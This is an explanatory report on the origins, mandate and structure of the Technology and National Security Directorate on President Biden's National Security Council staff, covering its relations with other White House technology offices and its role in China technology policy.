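# The Technology and National Security Directorate of the Biden National Security Council: Origins, Mandate and Structure

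## Background: how the National Security Council worked under Biden

The Technology and National Security Directorate coordinated United States policy on technology and national security, above all on technology competition with China. It was part of the White House's National Security Council (NSC) staff under President Joe Biden, who took office in January 2021. Tarun Chhabra headed it as senior director.

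Officials and reporters use "NSC" to mean the council of cabinet members that the president chairs, the committees that meet below it, or the White House staff that serves them all. In *The National Security Council* (2022), the Congressional Research Service distinguishes between the three. The directorate was part of the staff and had no seat on the council.

### The council, its committees and its staff

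Congress created the council in the National Security Act of 1947. During the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt had worked through personal advisers and a large number of interdepartmental committees, many of which, according to the Congressional Research Service, advised his advisers rather than him. The 1947 law brought the president together with the secretaries in charge of diplomacy and the armed forces. The original members also included the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, which handled industrial mobilisation, and the president could add the chairman of the Research and Development Board. The mobilisation arrangements proved unsatisfactory, and other agencies took over the work. By 2022 the statutory members were the president, the vice president and the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff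 (the country's senior military officer) and the director of national intelligence served as advisers, and the president could invite anyone else to attend.

The council's legal role is mostly to advise. The statute, *50 U.S.C. § 3021 National Security Council* (2023), makes all of the council's functions subject to "the direction of the President". Those functions are to advise on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together, to weigh the country's commitments against its military power, and to recommend policies on matters that concern several departments. In 2018 Congress added the task of coordinating the response to hostile foreign influence campaigns, but "without assuming operational authority".

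The full council cannot meet on every question, so most presidents have set up a hierarchy of committees beneath it. Each president decides how to organize them.

The council's staff of a few hundred people prepares the meetings, writes the papers and follows up on the decisions. Some are permanent employees of the Executive Office of the President, and others are on loan from departments for a year or two. The national security advisor, a post Jake Sullivan held from 2021 to 2025, directs the staff. The president appoints the advisor without a Senate vote. Some observers want to require one so that the advisor would have to testify before Congress, as cabinet secretaries do. Others answer that a president is entitled to confidential advice from close aides, and Congress has so far not required a vote.

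### Directorates and ranks

A directorate is a unit of the NSC staff that covers one region or subject and is led by a senior director. In *Organization of the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council* (2017), in the Federal Register, President Donald Trump similarly described the staff as a set of regional, issue-focused and functional directorates. Biden's team kept this structure. In *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021), the Biden-Harris Transition named 21 people to the staff, 14 of them as senior directors. Four of the 14 covered regions, such as Europe or South Asia. The others covered subjects, including climate and energy, global health security, and technology and national security, or held jobs that served the whole staff, such as press and relations with Congress.

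A coordinator ranks above a senior director and usually covers a wider field. Brett McGurk, for example, rose from director for Iraq in 2005 to senior director for Near East affairs in 2007 and coordinator for the Middle East and North Africa in 2021. Each deputy national security advisor covers a broad area of policy, and one of them, the principal deputy, stands in for the national security advisor in all areas. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall had been both a senior director and a White House coordinator before Biden made her homeland security advisor and a deputy national security advisor.

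Staff also held White House grades, which did not quite match their job titles. The guest list for the state dinner for the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, printed in the Washington Examiner article *Hunter Biden to attend state dinner honoring India’s Modi*, gives Kurt Campbell, the coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, as a Deputy Assistant to the President. It gives Chhabra, still a senior director at the time, as a Special Assistant to the President, one grade lower. Sullivan held the top grade, Assistant to the President, one above Campbell. Anne Neuberger, who held the new post of deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology (the "cyber deputy" from here on), had the same grade as Campbell.

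### National Security Memorandum 2

New presidents usually sign an early order setting the membership of the council and its committees. Biden signed his, National Security Memorandum 2 (NSM-2), on February 4, 2021. Four days later, John Bellinger, who had been the NSC's legal adviser under George W. Bush, wrote in his review, *National Security Memorandum 2*, that the overall structure resembled that of earlier presidents of both parties, with the council on top and three levels of committee below (Bellinger 2021).

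| Forum | Chair | Regular participants | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | The president | The members named in law, plus others whom the president adds | Advises the president, who decides |
| Principals Committee | The national security advisor | The Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security; the attorney general; the budget director; the UN ambassador; the head of the foreign aid agency; the White House chief of staff | Considers policy at cabinet level, without the president |
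| Deputies Committee | The principal deputy national security advisor | The deputies of the principals; the NSC legal adviser | Reviews the work of the committees below and takes up policy issues |
| Interagency policy committees | People whom the national security advisor picks, normally NSC staff | Officials of about assistant secretary rank from the departments concerned | Manage a subject from day to day |

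A question normally starts in a committee at the lowest level. Suppose some officials want to stop American firms from selling a certain machine to suppliers of a foreign army. The NSC staff member with that portfolio convenes the departments with a stake: the Defense Department because weapons are involved, the Commerce Department because it would have to write the rule, and the State Department because allies may sell the same machine. The committee works out the facts and options and settles what it can. Questions that it cannot settle, or that are too important for officials of that rank, go to the deputies, then to the principals, and finally, if necessary, to the president.

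Decisions took a shorter route down to the departments than options took up to the president. In NSM-2, quoted in *White House Memo Outlines Structure of National Security Council* (Edwards, 2021), Biden told the interagency policy committees to supply analysis to the senior committees and to "ensure timely responses to decisions made by the President". The committee that framed the options therefore also made sure that the departments carried out the decision, and its chair was involved in both stages.

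Under Trump's 2017 memorandum, published in the Federal Register, the Deputies Committee, where the departments sit, directed the creation of working committees. Biden gave the national security advisor the power to create them and choose their chairs. The Congressional Research Service describes consultation with the deputies as the usual practice, and Sullivan may well have consulted them, but he did not need their agreement to set up a committee on a technology subject and have one of his own staff chair it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Biden Aims for “Highest Standards of Transparency”*, recorded the other change to these committees, which was only to their name, from Trump's "policy coordination committees" to "interagency policy committees".

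Biden made the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) a regular member of the NSC. No president had done this before, according to Bellinger. Barack Obama's NSC order had included the OSTP director only when science or technology was on the agenda, and Donald Trump's had not listed the post.

The promotion applied only to the council itself, which Biden chaired. The OSTP director and his deputy still attended the Principals and Deputies Committees only when the subject called for them. Bellinger read the council membership as a statement about the standing of science. Even that statement seems to have weakened, since the White House's page about the NSC left the OSTP director off its list of regular attendees and included science and technology among the subjects for which other officials would be invited "when appropriate". The omission is unexplained,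 and may be an oversight or reflect who attended in practice.

Biden listed the cyber deputy, the national cyber director, who heads a separate White House office, and the secretary of commerce among those who might attend the council and the committees below it "as appropriate" or depending on the issue. The commerce secretary's position is striking in view of what came later, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses. These controls require a government licence to send certain goods or know-how abroad. No official whose main job was technology had a standing seat on the Principals Committee, and neither did the head of the department with the most important legal power over technology exports. The staff therefore had to make sure that the right people attended when a technology question came up.

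The White House said the long list of occasional guests was meant to bring domestic agencies into national security decisions more regularly. Bellinger saw a practical problem, because a meeting would have more than 20 officials if everyone on the list came, and more than 40 if each brought an aide.

NSM-2 gave the technology directorate a set of committees to work through and, through the national security advisor's choice of chairs, the chance to lead some of them. It did not create the directorate. The Biden-Harris Transition had announced Chhabra's post on January 8, four weeks before Biden signed the memorandum, and the Congressional Research Service's tables of everyone Biden had named as a member or attendee include no senior directors.

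NSM-2 is good evidence of who could call a meeting and who had a right to be there, but it is a limited guide to daily practice and poor evidence of whose view prevailed. When Trump issued his version, Loren DeJonge Schulman, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, cautioned in *President Trump’s National Security Council* (2017) that such memoranda had served "less as a playbook and more as a guideline" to who would usually be at the table. The same caution applies to Biden's memorandum.

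### What the staff cannot do

An NSC directorate does not issue regulations or run programmes. Congress gives those powers, and the money to use them, to departments and agencies. In the example of the machine above, the staff could convene every meeting and draft every paper, but the sale would still be legal until BIS changed its rules. Biden's instructions to the staff in other fields divided the work in the same way. In his counterterrorism policy, the White House's *National Security Memorandum*, he had the NSC staff coordinate the writing of guidance to the departments "through the NSM-2 process", while the departments kept their counterterrorism responsibilities.

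A unit without legal powers can still have considerable influence because its members chair the working committees, help decide which options reach the deputies, and work for the chair of the Principals Committee. The Congressional Research Service calls the staff a major factor in making policy and at times in carrying it out, and reports two opposing views of how it gained that role.

One camp thinks the National Security Council staff is too large. It argues that a large staff looks for work, and that fairly junior people in the White House end up micromanaging departments. The staff averaged about 50 people under George H. W. Bush in the early 1990s. The Congressional Research Service puts the later figure at 300 to 400, though that number probably dates from the Obama years, since the only later change it mentions is a 10 percent cut by Susan Rice, Obama's last national security advisor.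 The other camp argues that the staff grew because departments coordinate badly among themselves and somebody has to do it for them. It wants a law to make civilian departments work together, modelled on the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the military.

The size of the staff doesn't show which account is right, because the staff would grow under either. Technology policy offers some support for each. Export controls involve commerce, defence and diplomacy at once, so there is plenty to coordinate, but they also depend on technical detail that the licensing agency may know far better than a White House office does.

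### Why a president can open or close a directorate

Congress has some control over the NSC. It approves the NSC's budget and decides which offices carry statutory membership, adding the secretary of energy in 2007. In the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2017, it capped the policy staff at 200, so a president who opens a new directorate has to staff it within that limit. The NSC's total staff can be larger because the cap excludes people who do not work on policy.

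Congress has seldom written particular NSC jobs into law. The Congressional Research Service counted two in October 2022: a special adviser on international religious freedom and a coordinator of the work against foreign influence campaigns. Under the U.S. Code's *Section 3021 National Security Council*, the coordinator must report to congressional committees at least twice a year. A president who dropped either post would violate a statute, but no statute protected the post of senior director for technology or required its holder to report to Congress. The Senate does not confirm senior directors, and the NSC as a body rarely testifies on matters of substance, so Congress had few occasions to ask what the directorate was doing.

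The president decides how to organise the rest of the staff, and the next president can change it. In January 2025, after returning to office, Trump signed a new memorandum on the organisation of the NSC, without needing a vote in Congress. The memorandum "prevails over any prior orders, directives, memoranda, or other Presidential guidance" on the subject, including NSM-2 (White House, 2025).

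## Setting up the directorate: its place, mandate and staff

No law specified who in the White House should handle technology policy. Biden's team could give it to a new unit of the NSC staff, create a separate council for it, or leave most of it to the departments. Around the time Biden took office, former officials and researchers published plans for each option. Most of these plans appeared after the transition had named the head of the technology directorate, so they are better evidence of what the choice involved than of how the administration made it.

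### The competing designs

Brendan McCord, who had helped write the Pentagon's AI strategy, and Zoe Weinberg, who had worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, drew on more than 25 interviews for Brookings' *How the NSC can better tackle emerging technology threats*. In their account, the NSC had never covered new technologies consistently. Responsibility, they wrote, was split between the cyber directorate and the staff for defence policy or strategic planning, which produced no coherent strategy. They proposed two remedies, one based in the NSC and one in the agencies.

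Under the NSC-based design, the president would create an Emerging Technology Directorate to lead the interagency policy committees in its field and watch for new risks. A new deputy national security advisor would oversee both this directorate and the cyber directorate, giving the deputy some influence in the White House. Some of the directorate's staff would also work for OSTP, and others for the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House body that coordinates economic policy. McCord and Weinberg thought the link to the NEC would be especially useful for export controls and supply chains, because security officials working alone might give too little thought to economic costs.

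They also saw difficulties. "Emerging technology" is a clumsy heading for a portfolio. A disinformation campaign, for instance, relies on technology but usually grows out of a regional dispute that a regional directorate may already cover. Another deputy could also mean more meetings and more demands on the national security advisor's time.

The agency-based design would move most of the NSC's technology experts to the departments and let the agency that knew a subject best lead on it. The National Science Foundation, for example, might lead on security-related research. The national security advisor could still appoint someone to convene the agencies, but that person would not have a large staff. In the design's favor, most experts already work in the departments, and reforms there would outlast a single administration. Against it, McCord and Weinberg quote Christopher Kirchhoff, a former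 NSC senior director, who argued that no single department could lead on problems that are at once military, diplomatic, commercial, legal and ethical. Export controls seem a good example, because if the Commerce Department led, it would have to settle its own disputes with the Defense Department.

McCord and Weinberg thought the NSC-based design was quicker and "likely to work". They thought the agency-based design would be harder to carry out but might be more valuable in the long run.

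The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body that reported to Congress, proposed a larger structure in its final report in March 2021. The chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* called for a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president and run day to day by a new assistant to the president. The commission complained that the NSC, the NEC and OSTP each ran a separate process and that only the president and vice president could reconcile the results, which left "endless room for gadflies to run the gaps".

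The NSCAI drafted an executive order to create the council. The order listed 16 members, including the secretary of commerce, who had no standing seat on Biden's Principals Committee. The council would have written a national technology strategy every year and worked with the budget office to match spending to it, a kind of influence over budgets that no NSC directorate had.

But the council would have brought together many of the same cabinet secretaries as the NSC, and the draft order barred it from interfering with the departments' existing authority. On matters "relating primarily to national security", the council would have had to coordinate with the NSC through the cyber deputy. A rule on chip exports is both a security measure and a trade measure, so officials might have begun by arguing over which council was responsible for it. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, was still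 arguing for the council on June 9, 2021, in an interview that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) posted as *Former deputy secretary of defense calls for technology competitiveness council*.

CNAS had published its own plan, *Trust the Process*, on April 20. In it, Schulman and Riikonen (2021) criticized all three existing bodies. The NSC had the best process for convening departments but favored military and diplomatic tools. The NEC understood trade but was weak at following up on decisions. OSTP acted mostly as a technical adviser and seldom used its power to call meetings. They proposed a deputy national security advisor for technology competition who would report to the heads of all three, supported by a Technology Competition Coordination Office. The office would have had directorates for promoting American technology, protecting it and working with partners, and another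 for particular critical technologies.

This plan dealt directly with the split between security and economics. It also depended heavily on the president making clear that the deputy spoke for him, since an official with three superiors can easily end up without firm backing from any of them. Schulman and Riikonen themselves warned that a special office could turn technology competition into "its own isolated policy arena". To prevent that, they wanted the ordinary policy councils to include technology and trade officials from the start of their work, not just for the final review.

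### Which design the administration chose

Biden's setup looks most like the NSC-based design. It had a technology directorate, a deputy national security advisor with emerging technology in the title, and staff who also held posts at OSTP. Biden had also appointed a technology coordinator with positions at both the NSC and OSTP by the time Schulman and Riikonen published, and they urged that the job include economic security.

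Their worry had some basis. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed 33 former Biden officials for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), describe the technology directorate's staff as holding posts at both the NSC and OSTP. The link to the NEC ran through a separate International Economics Directorate, which kept responsibility for sanctions and foreign investment screening. McCord and Weinberg had wanted technology staff who also answered to the NEC, but in the arrangement Chivvis and Hsia describe, the economic view had to come from another directorate.

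The dates do not establish whether the White House followed the Brookings plan. The Brookings article came out after Biden had "already initiated some of these changes". *Emerging Technology & The Future of The National Security Council*, apparently an earlier version, dates from the last days of Trump's term, so the ideas were probably in circulation when the transition was choosing its staff. McCord and Weinberg thank Chhabra, along with about two dozen others, for his insights, and he may have given them the idea or taken it from them.

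### Creation, and an earlier technology office

The first public sign of the directorate was the Biden-Harris Transition's announcement of Chhabra's appointment on January 8, 2021, twelve days before the inauguration. The announcement gave his title and a short biography but did not describe his duties. Lamar Johnson, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, expected him to play a significant role in cybersecurity policy. The title made that a reasonable guess, but five days later the transition gave Neuberger the new post of cyber deputy.

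On February 2 the NSC's spokesperson, Emily Horne, told Axios for its article *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* that work on China extended into "virtually every NSC directorate". One of her examples was "technology and national security", under Chhabra. The directorate therefore existed as a working team within two weeks of the inauguration.

The directorate was new, as the Carnegie Endowment says, and so was its remit, but it was not the first NSC office for technology. In September 2018 Trump appointed William Happer, a Princeton physicist, to head what The Hill's *Climate skeptic to join NSC, advise Trump on emerging technologies* (2018) called the NSC's "office for emerging technologies". Happer was a senior director, the rank Chhabra later held. Northey (2018) reported in *Trump Hires Physicist Will Happer, Climate Science Critic, For NSC* that Happer said he would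 try to ensure federal decisions rested on "sound science and technology", and that NSC officials declined to give details of the job.

It is unclear how much of this office was left when Biden became president. McCord and Weinberg, who list Happer among the people they consulted, wrote of "creating" a technology directorate and mentioned only the cyber directorate as already existing. That suggests the office had closed or dwindled. Unlike the earlier office, Biden's directorate was clearly connected to China policy from its first weeks.

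### What the directorate was for

The White House does not appear to have published a charter for the directorate, so its mandate must be inferred from what officials said at the time and in later interviews.

The Carnegie Endowment gives the clearest account of the directorate's purpose, which it describes as coordinating policy on technology competition between the United States and China. This account appeared five years after the event and relies heavily on former officials. Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge that some of the officials' descriptions may be self-aggrandising, and they thank Chhabra for his help. Horne's remarks to Axios at the time offer some support for this account, but she also listed the teams for global health, defence, human rights and international economics. Her remarks therefore show that China was part of the technology team's work, but not that it was the main part.

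The directorate's position in the NSC supports the Carnegie account. In early 2021 the White House split the old Asia directorate into three and put them under Kurt Campbell, the Indo-Pacific coordinator. One of them, the China and Taiwan Directorate under Laura Rosenberger, coordinated overall China policy and handled direct diplomacy with Beijing. The technology directorate, organized by subject rather than region, sat outside Campbell's group, but much of its work concerned China. That focus may have eased the problem of scope that McCord and Weinberg had raised, because competition with China gave the staff a way to decide which technologies mattered most.

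According to the Carnegie Endowment, by the summer of 2021 the directorate had set out its approach to limiting chip exports in an internal technology strategy paper, which the Principals Committee approved. As far as is known, this paper is the closest the directorate had to a written mandate. Departments would have learned from it what the cabinet had agreed the staff should pursue, at least on chips.

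In public, Sullivan described a much wider policy. In a July 2021 speech published by the White House, he argued that authoritarian governments had used digital technology for their own ends while the United States took its lead for granted. In 1990 the country had more than 35 percent of the world's capacity to make semiconductors. Its share had since fallen by two-thirds, and it could no longer make the most advanced chips. Sullivan set out four aims in response.

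| Aim | What Sullivan included |
|---|---|
| Invest in American advantages | More federal money for research, chip factories, biotechnology, and a better welcome for foreign scientists and engineers |
| Promote democratic values | Technology that protects privacy, a stronger voice in the bodies that set technical standards, and resistance to digital surveillance and censorship |
| Protect American technology | Cybersecurity, reviews of data security, export controls, and the screening of investment |
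| Work with allies | A trade and technology council with the European Union, partnerships with Britain, Japan and South Korea, and a technology working group with Australia, India and Japan |

These were aims for the whole government. Congress had to provide the money for research and factories, and Neuberger or the departments were responsible for much of the protective work. The speech therefore explains the policy that the directorate served, but it is a poor guide to the directorate's own duties.

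Sullivan singled out Neuberger's post, calling it the first of its kind. He also said he had sworn in the first national cyber director, Chris Inglis, the day before. He did not name the technology directorate or Chhabra. This omission is probably little indication of the directorate's importance, since he was talking about cybersecurity at that point and both posts he named outranked a senior director. He spent only a few sentences on export controls, but said that "quieter initiatives" on them would "pick up the pace in the months ahead". Around the same time, the Principals Committee was approving the directorate's paper.

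### Chhabra and his staff

Chhabra came to the job from foreign policy. The Biden-Harris Transition listed his degrees from Stanford, Oxford and Harvard Law School. He wrote speeches at the Pentagon from 2013 to 2015, then served on Obama's NSC staff until 2017, working on strategic planning and human rights. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), in its profile *Tarun Chhabra*, notes his close working relationship with many of Biden's senior foreign policy staff.

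Chhabra's research after leaving government dealt with China and alliances. At the Brookings Institution he led a project on China's growing global influence with Rush Doshi, who joined the NSC as a China director in 2021. Chhabra then became a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Axios highlighted two reports he co-wrote in 2020. In February he and his co-authors argued that the United States must rely on alliances with other democracies to shape the future of AI, an idea that closely resembles the fourth of Sullivan's aims. In September they called for a National Science and Technology Analysis Center that would work from open sources, which shows that Chhabra was already thinking about what the government lacked for following foreign technology.

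By February 2026 Chhabra headed national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, according to *Tarun Chhabra*, a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

There seems to be no public list of the directorate's staff. The Carnegie Endowment identifies one other member of the technology team, Chris McGuire. Before joining the NSC, he was director of research at the NSCAI, on loan from the State Department. The administration hired him but did not create the council that the commission most wanted. Jason Matheny, who had directed CSET while Chhabra was there, became the technology coordinator, with a wider remit than the directorate's.

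CSET was an obvious place to recruit. Since the Trump years, its researchers and those at similar institutes had been working out how export controls could keep American and allied chips and chipmaking machines from China's military. Few NSC directors would have had time to do that research after taking office. Chhabra was also the kind of person McCord and Weinberg had expected an NSC-based design to draw on, someone "well-known in Washington" whose connections would bring immediate trust.

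Hiring from this circle also brought in a point of view. The Carnegie Endowment reports that a core group of officials arrived at the White House with a strong sense that chip restrictions would be necessary. That gave the directorate a head start, but it also meant the strongest challenges to the idea were likely to come from outside it. Schulman and Riikonen had advised the administration to recruit both experienced civil servants and people from innovative industries, including some who knew commercial supply chains. Chhabra, Matheny and McGuire all came from research institutes or government bodies rather than directly from technology companies.

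## Dividing technology policy among White House offices

Biden's White House divided technology policy among several offices. The technology directorate handled competition with China, the cyber deputy handled cybersecurity and some newer technologies, OSTP handled research, and the NSC's International Economics Directorate handled sanctions and foreign investment. A technology coordinator was responsible for overseeing the whole field. In practice the boundaries were less clear, and it is unclear whether anyone held the coordinator's post during about half of Biden's term.

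### The cyber deputy

The Biden-Harris Transition created the post of cyber deputy in January 2021 without defining the "emerging technology" in its full title. It chose Anne Neuberger for the job. She was then director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government communications. Her work there already included quantum-resistant cryptography, which uses codes designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers.

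The Hoover Institution, which later made Neuberger a fellow, describes her as the senior official responsible for national policy on cyber and emerging technologies. It says her portfolio included quantum computing, advanced telecommunications (5G and 6G mobile networks) and cyber warfare. As a deputy assistant to the president, she was one grade above Chhabra.

The NSC had a second senior director with technology in his title, Steven Kelly, an FBI agent on loan to the White House. IIoT Day's *Steven Kelly* calls him the senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's event page *Robert Knake* gives him nearly the same title. Kelly chaired the interagency policy committee on cyber and the group that responds to cyber incidents, as well as the process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws the government has found. He presumably worked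 for Neuberger.

The two directorates' names do little to distinguish them, since an advanced chip is both an emerging technology and a matter of national security. Their portfolios also overlapped. According to his Aspen Security Forum biography, Chhabra coordinated strategy on AI, semiconductors, advanced biotechnology and quantum information science, and quantum was also on Neuberger's list. His work, according to the same biography, also included policy on data security and on restricting foreign communications technology, both close to cybersecurity.

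Neuberger mostly dealt with attacks on computer systems. She brought 71 countries into a coalition against ransomware and helped write an executive order that set baseline security standards for federal networks. Chhabra mostly dealt with who could buy, build or finance the technology. He worked on export and investment controls and negotiated over them with Japan, South Korea, India, the European Union and others.

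Neuberger had a more direct rival in the national cyber director, whose office Congress had just created. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the law made the director the president's principal adviser on cyber policy and strategy relating to cyber defence.

### The technology coordinator

CSET, the institute Jason Matheny had founded, made his appointment public on Twitter on March 8, 2021, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments*. Matheny had earlier run the intelligence agencies' advanced research organization and co-led the government's 2016 plan for AI research.

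Jason Matheny was dual-hatted, meaning that he held posts at the NSC and OSTP at the same time. The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech National Security and China* (2024) counts three simultaneous positions, which CSET lists as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, NSC coordinator for technology and national security, and OSTP deputy director for national security. The first was a White House rank, so Nextgov's description of a "dual role" is more useful.

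The Carnegie Endowment describes his task as overseeing all aspects of technology policy, foreign and domestic. The OSTP post, which the White House could fill without Senate confirmation, gave him a role in the domestic half of that work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), OSTP's director had created the deputy directorships. By June 2023, Biden had not nominated anyone for the office's four authorized associate director posts.

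Matheny did not stay long. The RAND Corporation (2022), a research institution, announced on June 7 that he would become its president on July 5. It wrote that he had "recently led" White House technology policy, so he may have left before the announcement.

Matheny's two jobs were then split. By April 2023 Steve Welby, a former head of the engineering association IEEE, was the new OSTP deputy director for national security (IEEE-USA, 2023). Nobody appears in the public record as NSC coordinator for about two years after Matheny left. The post may have been vacant, or Chhabra may have done some of the work under his old title.

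On June 24, 2024, the program for the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024) listed Chhabra as senior director. On September 23, the Belfer Center's *A Conversation with Tarun Chhabra* listed him as deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. His title, or at least his public billing, changed that summer.

The new title put Chhabra in the same White House grade as Neuberger. The Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra* lists both his old and new titles, which show his promotion from special assistant to deputy assistant. But he does not seem to have taken over all of Matheny's role. His biographies mention no OSTP post, and OSTP's archived website still lists Welby as deputy director for national security. It is also unclear whether Chhabra's daily work changed much, because the Aspen biography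 gives one set of duties for all of 2021 to 2025. There seems to be no record of a successor as senior director.

### Shared staff and the economic boundary

Members of the technology directorate's staff also held positions at OSTP. The pairing was natural because OSTP had technical specialists and its own interest in the directorate's subjects. OSTP's *National Security*, the archived page about Welby's team, lists improving export and investment controls among the team's tasks. The staff list OSTP (2023) published that October includes an adviser on foreign investment reviews.

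Ben Buchanan may have been one of the staff who held posts at both OSTP and the NSC at once. The list gives his job as OSTP's assistant director for cybersecurity and AI, and he also served as an NSC director for technology and national security before becoming the White House special adviser on AI. The dates of his NSC post are uncertain, so he may have held the two jobs one after the other. Chhabra is not on the list.

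Dual-hatting linked the directorate to the government's scientists without requiring another committee. It may also have left some staff with two supervisors who wanted different things, although no former official seems to have complained publicly about this.

The NSC shared the International Economics Directorate with the NEC, which gave the directorate a similar link to economic policy. Peter Harrell was its senior director in early 2021, according to Axios. The directorate handled sanctions, oversaw investment screening, and led American work in the G7, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The departments do the screening through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

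The accounts conflict slightly on investment screening. The Carnegie Endowment assigns it to International Economics, separate from the technology portfolio, while the Aspen biography credits Chhabra with leading policy on both inbound and outbound investment controls. Both could be right. If a Chinese company tried to buy an American chip designer, International Economics might have overseen the review while Chhabra's staff advised on how important the chips were. A biography is also likely to credit its subject generously for shared work.

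### Reporting lines and Sullivan's weekly meeting

The public record does not establish who Chhabra reported to directly. The Carnegie Endowment's chart of the NSC's China policy structure has separate boxes for the cyber deputy, the technology coordinator and the technology directorate, but Chivvis and Hsia do not name his superior in their description of the directorate, and neither do his biographies.

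Chhabra could plausibly have reported to Matheny, whose title used the same words as the directorate's name and who was one grade above him. If so, the arrangement must have changed when Matheny left in 2022. Chhabra could also have reported to Neuberger, since the Brookings plan would have put the cyber and emerging technology directorates under one deputy. But Kelly's directorate already covered emerging technology, so it is less obvious that Neuberger would have needed Chhabra's as well. Chhabra may instead have reported directly to Sullivan or to the principal deputy.

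Even colleagues may not have been sure how the offices were organized. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Kurt Campbell's post as Indo-Pacific coordinator sometimes caused confusion about its place in the NSC's hierarchy, even though three directorates were clearly grouped under him.

Whatever the formal arrangement, Chhabra had regular access to Sullivan. Early in the term, Sullivan set up a weekly China strategy meeting for the senior directors of all the directorates with China-related work. He wanted to keep track of the many China efforts himself and to have the staff consider economic questions alongside strategic ones. Chhabra could therefore raise a problem with Sullivan, and hear objections from International Economics or the China directorate, without going through a deputy or coordinator. The meeting is good evidence of his access to Sullivan, but much weaker evidence of who assigned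 his work or approved his papers.

Such a meeting was useful because the NSC had also divided its work with the departments among separate interagency policy committees, set up in 2021 for China and Taiwan, technology competition, and international economics. A proposal to restrict investment in Chinese chip companies could reasonably have gone to any of the three.

### Four cases

Several officials divided responsibility for **quantum computing**. Neuberger led on the danger that a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects government and private data. The Hoover Institution calls her a principal architect of National Security Memorandum 10, in which Biden told agencies to list their vulnerable systems and move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The National Quantum Coordination Office, part of Welby's team at OSTP, handled research policy. Charles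 Tahan was its director in October 2023. Chhabra dealt with competition with China and cooperation with allies on quantum technology.

Neuberger is again the documented lead for **5G networks**, but there is less evidence, mainly the Hoover Institution's description of her portfolio, written after she left office. Chhabra also had a claim to the issue through his work on restricting communications technology and services, which can keep Chinese equipment out of American networks. The State Department had a part too, because its China coordination office, known as China House, could put China's 5G ambitions on the agenda when the secretary of state met foreign officials.

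The Treasury Department led the work on **limits on US investment in Chinese technology**. On August 9, 2023, Biden ordered it to prohibit certain investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The order covered share purchases, loans, joint ventures and the construction of new facilities. The administration wanted to cut off the scientific and engineering help that American investors often bring. A former Treasury official told Chivvis and Hsia that the purpose had little to do with money, which China already had in abundance. The Treasury issued its final rule on October 28, 2024.

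The lead within the White House is harder to identify. Chhabra's Aspen biography credits him with outbound investment policy. International Economics, which worked on inbound investment, would have been an equally natural choice, but Chivvis and Hsia name neither directorate as the order's author. The claim for Chhabra is better documented, though it rests on his own biography.

The **National Security Memorandum on AI** of October 2024 is the hardest to attribute. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan (2024) presented it as the country's first strategy for using AI in national security and managing its risks. Biden directed the security agencies to protect the supply of advanced chips from foreign interference and to make foreign threats to American AI companies a top-tier intelligence priority. He also directed officials to warn those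 companies promptly about spying and cyberattacks, and to speed up visas for people working on emerging technologies.

Another part of the memorandum dealt with the government's own use of AI. Agencies had to propose easier ways to work with AI and cloud computing companies that did not normally sell to them, and Sullivan said the administration was pushing agencies to share computing resources. The memorandum also called for the first government-wide framework for managing AI risks in national security, with commitments to avoid harmful bias and maintain effective human oversight. The remaining part dealt with cooperation with other countries.

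Sullivan thanked staff from the NSC, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department for producing the memorandum but did not name a drafter. By that December, Buchanan was the special adviser on AI in the office of the White House chief of staff. In *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview that month at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, he said the memorandum was one of the products that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required.

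When the interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that the administration's AI documents read like the work of different administrations, Buchanan replied that "the same people" had written them. He cannot have meant this quite literally, since he then credited OSTP's Alondra Nelson and her team with leading the earliest one, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. But the memorandum assigned a study of AI's energy needs to his own office, the chief of staff's, and he called the study a task "that we gave to ourselves", which suggests that the office helped write the memorandum.

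The directorate probably contributed, since AI was in Chhabra's portfolio. That June he had discussed AI and national security at the Council on Foreign Relations with Maher Bitar, the NSC's coordinator for intelligence and defence policy. But neither Sullivan nor Buchanan singled out the directorate, and the evidence supports only the broader claim that NSC staff led the work with help from the chief of staff's office and the security agencies.

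### The case for dividing the field, and against it

Workload is probably the best reason for the division. A serious cyberattack needs attention the same day, while a new export rule can take more than a year of analysis and negotiation. If one directorate had handled both, its staff would have kept putting off the slower work to deal with emergencies. The two jobs also require different knowledge. Neuberger and Kelly had spent years on cyber operations and investigations, whereas Chhabra's team knew about China, alliances and the chip supply chain. A separate economics directorate also gave someone on the NSC staff reason to ask what a restriction would cost.

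Chivvis and Hsia think the Biden team was more organized and deliberate about technology than its predecessor sometimes was. This counts in favor of the people and the process, but it does not show whether a single, larger directorate would have done better.

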